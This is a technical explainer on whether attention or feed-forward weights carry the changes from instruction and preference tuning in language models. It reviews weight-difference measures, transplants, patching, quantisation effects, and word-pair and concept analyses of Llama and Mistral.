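# Attention versus feed-forward weights as carriers of instruction tuning and preference tuning

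## Attention and feed-forward modules, and three ways to test which carries the change

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers turn it into an assistant with a second, much shorter round of training. Instruction tuning trains the base model on prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning then trains it towards responses that people or programs judged better than others. Both steps change the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) but not its architecture, so the difference between the base model's weights and the assistant's must explain why the assistant follows instructions and the base model does not.

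Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention module, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward module (often called the MLP or FFN), which transforms each token's vector separately. Most of a model's weights are in these modules, but it is not obvious which kind holds the change that tuning makes. Knowing this would help developers decide which weights to train when memory is limited and which to inspect after safety training.

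### One token's path through a layer

Given the prompt "Summarise this report:", a model predicts the first word of its answer at the last token, the colon. At any layer, the colon has a vector of several thousand numbers called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every earlier module. Modules read from this sum and add to it, and all communication between layers passes through it.

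The attention module comes first. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at token $i$ after a normalisation step that rescales it. Each head then computes

$$q_i = x_iW_Q,\qquad k_j = x_jW_K,\qquad v_j = x_jW_V$$

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j\Big)W_O$$

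where $d_k$ is the length of the query vector $q_i$, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If a head at the colon gives 0.9 of its attention to "Summarise", then what it adds to the colon's residual stream is mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "Summarise". The query and key weights settle which tokens the head reads. The value and output weights settle what it copies from them. As Elhage and colleagues stress, these are separable operations, so "tuning changed the attention module" can mean two rather different things.

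The feed-forward module comes next, and it works on the colon's vector alone. In most recent models it has a gated form with three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The formula splits into neurons, where neuron $j$ consists of column $j$ of the gate and up matrices, which together detect a pattern in $x$, and row $j$ of the down matrix, the vector the neuron adds when that pattern is present.

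With $z$ for the residual stream, the whole layer is two additions:

$$z' = z + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(\mathrm{Norm}(z)),\qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'))$$

The feed-forward module holds two thirds of a layer's weights in the classic design and a larger share in newer models. The parameter counts in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) imply that Qwen2.5-32B has about 4 billion weights in attention and about 27 billion in feed-forward modules. This difference in size skews any comparison that adds up change over a whole module.

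### What tuning does to the weights

Instruction tuning minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$, the total negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens $y_t$ of a good response, each given the prompt $x$ and the response so far. At every step the training program computes how a small change to each weight would alter this loss, then adjusts all the weights at once. The procedure doesn't single out attention or feed-forward weights, so we need experiments to find out where the change ends up.

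Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Older forms of preference tuning first train a separate reward model on such pairs and then apply reinforcement learning, and DPO skips the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics: the model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

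Developers often run these methods in sequence. Tulu 3, an openly documented family of assistants, starts from a Llama-3.1-8B base model and goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) treats these checkpoints as cumulative stages of one lineage. Subtracting the base model from the final assistant therefore gives the combined change from all three stages. Isolating the change from DPO requires subtracting the instruction-tuned checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint.

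A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Experimenters can choose which matrices get an adapter, so LoRA is convenient for experiments that change only one kind of module.

### Routing and storage

Most work on this question starts from the view that, in a base model, attention routes information and feed-forward layers store knowledge. The storage view goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the older, ungated feed-forward layer as $f(xK^\top)V$ and observed that it is almost a lookup table. Each row of $K$ is a key that the input may match, and the corresponding row of $V$ is a value that the layer adds in proportion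 to the match.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, while in the higher layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The evidence on values is thinner. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that actually followed in the key's top passage. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance.

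The idea that attention routes information owes much to Elhage and colleagues, who call moving information the fundamental action of attention heads. They based this on analyzing toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward modules. Their account of what heads can do is convincing, but they couldn't use those models to compare heads with feed-forward modules.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models to memorise random 100-bit strings, then trained them on new strings until the models forgot the old ones. When they restored the old feed-forward weights in one-layer models but kept the new attention weights, recall of the forgotten strings rose above chance, as expected if the feed-forward module had stored them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which is about building feed-forward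 modules that store facts, also cites probing and editing studies as strong evidence for storage in these modules.

*Darkness Visible* (2026), however, re-examined "knowledge neurons", feed-forward neurons that an earlier attribution method had identified as storing particular facts. Largely the same neurons appeared for nearly all of 20 different prompts, which is odd if each stores its own fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas losing stored knowledge should have lowered it. Only switching off attention heads lowered it, by 1.4 points. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists two rival hypotheses, one that feed-forward layers store knowledge and the other that attention plays the more important part.

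The division of labour between attention and feed-forward modules is unsettled even for base models, and extending it to tuning requires a further inference. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that tuned heads pick up more word relations involving instruction verbs, while feed-forward layers turn existing knowledge towards users' tasks. This is a natural guess, but the module that stores facts about Rome need not be the one that changes when training teaches a model to answer politely, so "attention routes, feed-forward stores" is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

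### How much moved, what is enough, what the model depends on

The test that needs the least compute compares the weights of two checkpoints by calculating the relative change in each matrix, $\lVert W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}\rVert / \lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This measures how much the weights changed, but not what effect the change had. A large change has no effect if it lies along a direction that no input uses, and a small change can alter the output when the model's top choices are nearly tied.

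Module-restricted tuning tests whether a model can learn the behaviour when only its attention modules, or only its feed-forward modules, are trained and all other weights are frozen. If attention-only training succeeds, the attention weights can store the behaviour, but ordinary training, which updates all the weights, may store it elsewhere.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to take that gap seriously. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used a tracing method to find the layers in which each fact had its effect. They then overwrote the facts by editing the feed-forward weights of one layer at a time. In most layers, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was close to zero, and at layer 6, the editing method's default, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7%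 of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. The experiment compares layers rather than kinds of module, but in both cases a good place to make a change need not be where the model stores the original information.

The remaining tests measure what the finished model depends on. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Shao and Wu did this to a run of middle layers in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing any of the three feed-forward matrices reduced the model's conversation to nonsense, while zeroing the attention output matrix left it sensible. They report this for one conversation and say that others showed similar patterns. Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about tuning, because much of what a behaviour requires was there before tuning, and a base model presumably also needs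 its feed-forward layers to produce a sentence. Ablation can also miss components that matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that take over when another head is removed. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

A weight transplant is better aimed. One copies a component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and measures how much of the gap between the two closes:

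$$\text{restoration} = \frac{F(\text{base with transplant})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

where $F$ is any score for the behaviour. Shao and Wu tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it trained on worked reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original scored 6.7% and the reasoning version 23.3%. Copying over only the attention output matrices brought the original to 20%, a restoration of 0.8, whereas copying the query, key and value matrices, or the feed-forward modules, brought it to zero. That looks decisive until one counts the problems: the AIME has 30 a year, so the gain is four extra answers. And at 7 billion parameters the same transplant brought no notable improvement. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch between the two models' normalisation weights. If so, a failed transplant may mean only that the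 new part does not fit the old ones, and the zero for the feed-forward modules, whose recipient produced repetitive gibberish, says little about what those modules carry.

Activation patching replaces a component's output during one run with its output from another run. Unlike a transplant, it leaves all weights unchanged. In the standard version, both runs use the same model on different prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To study tuning, one can give the base and tuned models the same prompt and paste the tuned component's output into the base model's run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, pasting from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting the other way tests whether it is necessary.

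### Carrying a change and showing it

Suppose that a two-layer base model rambles when given "Summarise this report:", that its tuned version writes a summary, and that tuning changed only one neuron, in the first feed-forward module. This neuron now adds a vector $m$ to the residual stream of any command verb. In pretraining, $m$ marked headings. An attention head in the second layer, whose weights tuning did not change, scores each token by how much $m$ its residual stream contains.

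In the base model, neither "Summarise" nor "report" contains any $m$, so both score 0 and, ignoring other tokens, the head at the colon splits its attention 50 to 50 between them. In the tuned model, "Summarise" scores 2, and the split becomes 88 to 12, since $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$. The head now copies mostly from the command, which changes the answer. The neuron is the carrier, the component whose changed weights account for the changed behaviour. Because the change also shows in the head's attention pattern, anyone who compared attention patterns before and after tuning would wrongly conclude that tuning had changed the head.

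The tests give these results:

| Test | First-layer neuron | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | above zero | exactly zero |
| Weight transplant into the base model | summary appears | no effect |
| Activation patching into the base model | summary appears | summary appears |
| Ablation in the tuned model | summary disappears | summary disappears |
| Training only this kind of module | can succeed | can succeed |

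Attention-only training can succeed because the head's key weights could learn to pick out the word "Summarise" directly. Only the top two rows distinguish the neuron from the head. In a real model, the weight difference is much weaker evidence, because full tuning changes nearly every matrix at least slightly.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a vector added at one layer changes the output of later modules in ways that no simple function of the vector predicts. It even changes how later attention modules draw information from other tokens. Activation patching can make a late component look all-important because its inputs already reflect every upstream change. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed their transplant method to address this problem. They argue that a strong patching effect marks a place where a signal gathers or passes through,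 and does not by itself show that the component's own weights carry the difference. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states.

In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of key and value weights, so transplanting those weights for one head also changes the other heads that share them. Sun and colleagues therefore transplant only a head's query and output weights, whereas they transplant all of a neuron's weights. This method does not credit any head with changes that tuning made to the shared key or value weights, which biases the comparison somewhat towards neurons.

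## How far the weights of each module move

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of the assistant trained from it gives one number per weight, or about 218 million for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing attention with feed-forward modules requires condensing these into one or two numbers per module. There are several reasonable ways to do that, and which module appears to have moved most can depend on the method.

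### Three summaries of the same change

Take all the matrices of one module together. Write $W$ for their weights before tuning, $\Delta$ for the change and $n$ for the number of weights. The relative change is then $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, with the same norm as before (its full name is the Frobenius norm). Two other common summaries are

$$\text{mean change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{share}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{all}}\rVert^2}$$

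where $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ covers every module in the comparison. The share uses squares because squared norms add up across modules and plain norms do not.

A module's share of the total weight change is the easiest measure to misread, since bigger modules tend to get bigger shares. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and each layer has 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons. The query and output matrices have $4{,}096^2$ weights each, about 16.8 million. The key and value matrices are a quarter of that size, because every four heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer therefore has 42 million attention weights. The gate, up and down matrices have $4{,}096\times14{,}336$ weights each, for a total of 176 million feed-forward weights per layer.

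If tuning moved every weight in the layer by the same amount, the feed-forward module would account for $176/(176+42)$, or 81%, of the squared change, and the norm of its change would be $\sqrt{176/42}\approx 2.05$ times that of attention, even though no weight moved more than any other. If each attention weight moved twice as far as each feed-forward weight, the feed-forward module would still account for 51% of the squared change.

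This baseline differs between models. The dimensions that Sun and colleagues list for the three Llama models in their study imply the following:

| Model | Attention weights per layer | Feed-forward weights per layer | Feed-forward share if all weights move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 million | 75 million | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 million | 176 million | 81% |
| Llama-2-13B | 105 million | 212 million | 67% |

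A feed-forward share of 75% would therefore be unremarkable in the 3B model, a little low in the 8B model and rather high in the 13B model.

Relative change and mean change both take out the number of weights, but they can still disagree, because relative change also depends on how large the weights were to begin with. Here is an invented example for the 8B layer. The attention weights have a typical size of 0.02 and typically change by 0.00015, while the feed-forward weights have a typical size of 0.01 and change by 0.0001. ("Typical" means the root mean square, which is the norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$.)

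| Measure | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change per weight | 0.00015 | 0.0001 |
| Relative change | 0.75% | 1% |
| Share of squared change | 35% | 65% |

Attention moved 1.5 times as far per weight as the feed-forward module, but the feed-forward module moved further relative to the size of its starting weights. The feed-forward module also accounts for more of the total change, though less than the 81% expected from its size alone. Relative change is probably the best default for comparing modules, because a matrix with larger weights produces larger outputs, so the same absolute change affects them less. However, a result that holds for only one of the three measures is weak evidence of a difference between the modules.

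A low mean can also hide a few large changes, which affect the norm more. If 100 weights each move by 1, the norm of the change is 10 and the mean is 1. If only one of those weights moves, by 10, the norm is still 10 but the mean falls to 0.1.

### Three Llama models before and after tuning

Sun and colleagues compared the three Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions, layer by layer. In all three pairs, the feed-forward weights changed more than the attention weights. Within the feed-forward modules of the 3B model, the gate matrices changed the most.

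The number of weights probably doesn't explain this result. Sun and colleagues describe the changes as relative in the caption to their plots and as average parameter changes in the text, and either measure would correct for the larger number of weights in feed-forward modules. It is unclear whether the result depends on how large the weights were before tuning. If the changes are relative, feed-forward modules could come out ahead merely because their weights started smaller, as in the invented example. This objection doesn't apply if the changes are averages per weight.

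The gate result suggests that tuning may have had more effect on when existing neurons respond than on what they add to the residual stream, since the gates help detect patterns and don't set the content of a neuron's output. But Sun and colleagues single out the gates only for the smallest of the three models.

Sun and colleagues present the comparison as consistent with their main conclusion, drawn from transplants, that tuning encodes instruction following in a sparse set of neurons. They also say that it isn't a causal test. It is rather weak even as supporting evidence. An average over a module cannot show that the change is sparse, because it can be the same whether a few neurons moved a lot or all of them moved a little. The difference also includes the effects of everything else the models learned in tuning. The Llama 3 assistants went through preference tuning as well as instruction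 tuning, and their developers trained them on mathematics, code and safety along with the formatting instructions that Sun and colleagues study. So the comparison shows that feed-forward weights moved more during tuning as a whole, but not that this movement came from learning to follow instructions.

### Shape and distance

*Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite, but its measures describe the shape of a matrix's spectrum, not how far the weights moved. It compares models that different developers built from Qwen3-4B-Base. The feed-forward matrices it examined were nearly the same across models by two of its measures, while the largest differences were in attention.

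Any weight matrix can be written as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ act as rotations and $\Sigma$ is a list of non-negative numbers called singular values. In words, the matrix rotates its input, stretches it by a different factor along each axis, and rotates it again. The columns of $U$ and $V$, called singular vectors, give the directions that the matrix reads and writes. The spectrum records only the stretching factors.

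The main measure in *Benchmark Shadows* is an exponent $\alpha$, found by squaring a matrix's singular values to get numbers $\lambda$ and fitting a curve proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ to the upper tail of their distribution. A low $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, where the matrix stretches a few directions far more than the rest. Zou and colleagues treat an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 as a sign of a well-trained matrix. They also use the effective rank, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the stretching.

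Neither quantity depends on $U$ or $V$, so both would stay the same even if tuning rotated all of a matrix's input and output directions so that it responded to entirely different inputs. The weights can therefore change a lot while the spectrum stays stable.

The models in the comparison show that this is more than a theoretical worry. One of them, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, can read images as well as text. Zou and colleagues measured the relative change of its attention value matrices and found 140–150% in layers 2 to 20, with almost no correlation between the new weights and the base model's. These two figures are really one finding. If two matrices have the same norm and their correlation is close to zero, then

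$$\lVert A-B\rVert^2=\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2-2\langle A,B\rangle\approx 2\lVert A\rVert^2$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The relative change is then $\sqrt2$, or about 141%. In other words, the value matrices in those 19 layers resemble the base model's about as closely as unrelated matrices of the same size would.

Yet the spectra barely changed. The proportion of all weight matrices with $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 was 69.05% in both the base model and Qwen3-VL. The only conspicuous spike in the $\alpha$ of Qwen3-VL's value matrices was at layer 23, which was not among the layers that moved furthest; its relative change was only about 20%.

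A short round of tuning is also unlikely to produce a change of 141%. Zou and colleagues call the change deep reparametrization and say that their comparison cannot identify its cause. The numbers would look much the same if those layers had started from different weights, so they are weak evidence of what instruction tuning typically does. In the other two image-reading models, InternVL3.5-4B and AndesVL-4B, the value matrices changed by only about 20% throughout, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

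The claim that feed-forward modules are stable is based mostly on their up matrices. Across four instruction-tuned models, $\alpha$ and a related count of effective features were nearly identical in these matrices, whereas $\alpha$ in the attention value matrices differed between models. But the up matrices did differ on another measure, which Zou and colleagues call $\lambda_{\min}$ and interpret as the floor of the spectrum. The four models ranked in the same order by this measure across layers, with gaps that widened from about 0.5 in the early layers to about 1.5 beyond layer 20.

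Further training also changed the up matrices. Zou and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions with "thinking" versions, which developers train to reason at length before answering. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the effective rank of the up matrices rose sharply in some layers and fell in others. In AndesVL, the effective rank hardly changed in any layer, even though the weights did.

Their controlled experiments support a similar view. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, each time on about 1.2 trillion tokens. In two of the runs they narrowed the first half of the training data, either by repeating a tenth of it ten times or by having another model rewrite it in simpler and more standard forms. This changed the $\alpha$ of the value matrices in the deeper layers but hardly affected that of the up matrices. However, the change in the up matrices'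 effective rank between checkpoints did depend on the data. These experiments covered pretraining, so they are weak evidence about tuning.

Zou and colleagues report relative change only for the value matrices, so their paper doesn't show whether feed-forward weights moved less than attention weights. Their finding and the one from the Llama models can both be true, because feed-forward weights could move further while the overall shape of their spectra stays the same.

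### A hybrid model and its number formats

How far weights appear to move can depend on the precision in which a developer stores them, as well as on learning. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) encountered this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* when they tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters. To reduce small mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a command that had already failed, they trained it on the actions in a stronger model's successful attempts. This is a narrow form of instruction tuning.

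Nemotron-3.5 is a hybrid model with 88 layers, of which only 8 are attention layers. Another 40 are Mamba layers, which also carry information from token to token, but through a running summary of fixed size instead of by accessing each earlier token directly. The remaining 40 are mixture-of-experts layers, in which the feed-forward module consists of 512 smaller ones called experts. A router sends each token through 22 of these, and a shared expert processes every token.

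Sandha and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, the input projections of the Mamba layers and the shared experts. They then added the adapters to the original weights and saved the result. The Mamba projections accounted for 52% of the squared change that remained after this step, the shared experts for 43% and attention for 6%.

Attention's 6% is low mostly because the model has fewer attention layers than Mamba layers or shared experts. An average attention layer moved about three quarters as far as an average Mamba layer and about four fifths as far as an average shared expert.

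The split also depends on where one counts the Mamba layers, which are the only modules besides attention that move information between tokens. If one groups them with attention, the two together hold 57% of the change and the feed-forward side holds 43%. Sandha and colleagues froze the 512 routed experts in each layer, however, which limited how much the feed-forward side could change. The shares therefore describe how the change divided among the modules they chose to train, not where it would have gone if all the weights had been free to move.

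Rounding can also make a module with larger weights seem to have changed less than another, even when tuning adds the same amount to the weights of both. The standard release of Nemotron-3.5 stores weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the weight. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01 and about 0.00012 near 0.02. If tuning adds 0.00005 to a stored weight near 0.01, the sum rounds up to the next value. If it adds the same amount to a stored weight near 0.02, the sum rounds back to the original value.

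Rounding had a large effect in this model because Sandha and colleagues had deliberately kept the update tiny. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap to the next value that could be stored. After rounding, about 2.6% of the adapted weights differed from the original, and the norm of the saved change was 34% of the norm of the learned change. The direction also shifted, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 between the learned and saved changes (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

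NVIDIA also publishes a compressed release of the same model, with the attention and Mamba projections in 8 bits and the shared experts in 4 bits. Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into this version to see what would survive. The norms they report imply these shares of the squared change:

| Modules | As learned | Saved in the 16-bit release | Saved in the compressed release |
|---|---|---|---|
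| Attention | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Mamba input projections | 58% | 52% | 80% |
| Shared experts | 36% | 43% | 0% |

The attention share is more than three times as large in the compressed release as in the other, although training was identical. It rises because attention lost less of its update than the other modules did. Attention retained 12% of the norm of its update and the Mamba projections retained 8%, while the gaps between 4-bit values are so wide that no weight in the shared experts changed. Someone who had only the compressed checkpoints would conclude that tuning had not changed the feed-forward weights at all.

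For the compressed model they released, Sandha and colleagues adjusted the training to the number format. They froze the shared experts, adapted a different set of 16-bit matrices in the mixture-of-experts layers, and raised the learning rate fourfold for the 8-bit modules. The Mamba projections then accounted for 78% of the change, attention for 12%, and the mixture-of-experts matrices for 10%. These shares depend on the number format, which affected both which modules they trained and how much of each update survived.

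Rounding on this scale is probably not a problem for the Llama comparison, because full tuning usually moves weights much further than the saved change in Nemotron-3.5, which was about 0.003% of the original norm. Rounding matters more for claims about sparsity, which depend on how many weights changed at all. In the 16-bit release, more than 97% of the adapted weights are identical to the base model's. The adapter's update included changes to many more weights than the ones that differ, but rounding erased those that were too small for the format. The sparsity therefore doesn't show that coding skills are stored in a small set of weights. It is worth checking for this effect before interpreting a sparse difference.

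### Size of change and performance

If larger changes reliably meant better behaviour, weight differences would be a decent guide to where the behaviour is. To a first approximation, the effect of a small change on some score $F$ is

$$F(W+\Delta)-F(W)\approx\sum_i \Delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_i}$$

Moving a weight affects the score in proportion to how sensitive the score is to that weight, and movements that lower the score cancel movements that raise it. Changes with the same norm can therefore raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

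Sandha and colleagues provide an unusually clean comparison between the released model and a second adapter trained on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate and objective. The released model's training computed the loss on the rounded weights throughout and imitated the arithmetic of the software that would later run the model. For the second, ordinary adapter, rounding came only at the end. Both versions finished with a relative weight change of 0.0031% and kept 34% of the norm of the learned update. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the released model scored 69.1% and the ordinary one 63.5%. The original model scored 63.3% in the same set-up, so the ordinary adapter gained almost nothing despite moving the weights just as far.

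The 5.6-point difference amounts to five tasks, averaged over four runs of each model. It may slightly overstate the released model's advantage, because Sandha and colleagues had used some of the same tasks to choose which checkpoint to release. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs that they did not use for this choice, the released model scored 72.3%, the ordinary one 70.5% and the original 71.1%. The released model was still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

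Sandha and colleagues tested four checkpoints from the training run. The best one's weights had moved an intermediate distance, and the checkpoints whose weights had moved further solved fewer tasks.

The models in *Benchmark Shadows* allow a rougher comparison over much larger distances, and at least for their value matrices, how far the weights moved is a poor predictor of what the model learned. The value matrices of InternVL3.5 and AndesVL both moved about 20% from the same base model. InternVL3.5 scored 54.4 on MathVision, a test of mathematical problems with images, and AndesVL scored 27.1. On DocVQA, which tests questions about scanned documents, AndesVL led 96 to 92.4. Qwen3-VL, which changed by 140–150% in over half its layers, scored 51.6 on MathVision, slightly below InternVL3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper restructuring goes along with broader ability, but it is hard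 to see much of a relationship in three models from three developers who used different data and image encoders.

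## What changed inside LLaMA and Mistral after instruction tuning

The size of a weight change does not show what the changed weights now respond to. Wu and colleagues tried to find out by describing each attention head as a list of word pairs and each feed-forward module as a list of concepts, then comparing the lists before and after tuning. Their paper is the source of the claim that tuning shifts attention heads towards instruction words and feed-forward layers towards users' tasks. Researchers still cite this claim as established. For example, *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which is about how models process repeated information, treats both parts of it as a sign of deep changes in representation.

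This is an early result, though, and all four models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each. One pair is LLaMA and Vicuna, which its developers made by tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The other pair is Mistral and Mistral-Instruct.

### Word pairs from query and key weights

If a head receives only the embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$ of two words, the dot product of query and key splits into one term per dimension $d$:

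$$q_a\cdot k_b=\sum_d (e_a\cdot w^Q_d)(e_b\cdot w^K_d)$$

Here $w^Q_d$ and $w^K_d$ are the $d$-th columns of the head's query and key matrices. Each head in LLaMA-7B has 128 such pairs. A term is large when word $a$ matches the query column and word $b$ matches the key column, so each pair links one set of words to another.

For every query-key column pair, Wu and colleagues listed the 100 words that activated each column most. Pairing every word in one list with every word in the other gives 10,000 word pairs, many of them meaningless because a single column responds to several unrelated things. They therefore kept only pairs whose words had similar GloVe vectors, which are built from how often words occur together. A word's cut-off was its average similarity to 1,000 frequent words plus 1.96 standard deviations, and a pair's similarity had to exceed the higher of its two words' cut-offs.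 They described each head by the pairs that came up most often across its columns.

One pair of columns in a late layer of LLaMA, for example, linked computer words such as "icon" and "keyboard", but also "dense" and "bright". In Vicuna the same columns linked "GPU" and "motherboard" and no longer linked "dense" and "bright".

The lists for LLaMA and Vicuna differed more in deeper layers. Even in the last layer, most pairs remained, with the first eight heads each keeping between 62% and 72% of theirs.

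To test whether the changes were related to instructions, the researchers compared 45 instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 common verbs. For each verb, they took the heads where the number of pairs containing it had changed and calculated the percentage where that number had risen. At 50%, as many heads gained pairs as lost them.

| Models | Layers | Instruction verbs | Common verbs | p-value |
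|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Vicuna | 1–8 | 65.96% | 49.61% | 0.005 |
| | 9–16 | 62.30% | 50.72% | 0.133 |
| | 17–24 | 52.15% | 50.87% | 0.879 |
| | 25–32 | 43.49% | 48.71% | 0.486 |
| Mistral to Mistral-Instruct | 1–8 | 68.92% | 52.72% | 0.011 |
| | 9–16 | 55.62% | 51.84% | 0.670 |
| | 17–24 | 66.92% | 52.95% | 0.064 |
| | 25–32 | 57.04% | 52.13% | 0.570 |

Instruction verbs gained significantly more than common verbs only in the first eight layers. In LLaMA's last eight layers, where the lists changed most, they did slightly worse than common verbs. The claim that heads shift toward instruction words therefore applies, at best, to the bottom quarter of the model.

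Eight tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. Only LLaMA's result remains significant when the threshold is divided by eight, to 0.00625. Both LLaMA's and Mistral's results pass if the threshold is instead divided by four, the number of tests per family. I would put more weight on the agreement between two separately developed families than on either p-value. The effect is probably real, but with only two results it is still rather uncertain.

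The spread between verbs is another reason for caution. If each changed head were equally likely to gain or lose pairs for a verb, independently of the others, the share over $n$ heads would have a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points. For common verbs in LLaMA's first eight layers, the standard deviation is 32 points, which implies an $n$ of about 2.4. A typical verb's percentage may therefore be based on only a few of the 256 heads in those layers, though the true number could be higher if heads change together.

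Raw word embeddings are also a poor approximation of the input to attention heads in deep layers. In the first layer, they are nearly the real input, apart from normalisation and position encoding. By layer 20, the residual stream at "write" also contains the output of 19 earlier layers, including information from other tokens. This supports the main finding, because the method is most reliable in the layers where it found an effect. However, finding no effect in higher layers is weak evidence that nothing happened there.

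The word lists depend on the embeddings and the head's weights, and full tuning can change both. The lists leave out the value and output weights, so they cover which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them.

### Concepts from feed-forward weights

For the feed-forward modules, Wu and colleagues examined the output matrix, whose rows are the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. Single rows tend to mix several meanings, so they looked for the main directions along which the rows vary. Subtracting the average row from every row gives a matrix $\widetilde W$, and the directions are the vectors $v_r$ that satisfy

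$$\widetilde W^\top\widetilde W\,v_r=\lambda_r v_r$$

where a larger $\lambda_r$ means that the rows vary more along $v_r$. This is principal component analysis. The researchers took the top 300 of the 4,096 directions in each layer and listed the 15 words whose output embeddings reached furthest along each one.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) then summarised each list of words as a concept, or replied that it could not if no single concept fitted more than half the words. It then named the tasks the concept could be useful for and assigned the concept to a linguistic level (sound, word form, syntax or meaning). A concept could count towards several tasks.

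| Concepts useful for | LLaMA | Vicuna | p-value | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.47% | 53.50% | 0.015 | 54.10% | 53.53% | 0.195 |
| Coding | 28.64% | 29.45% | 0.035 | 29.72% | 31.90% | 0.00001 |
| Mathematics | 5.04% | 5.21% | 0.519 | 4.75% | 5.31% | 0.005 |
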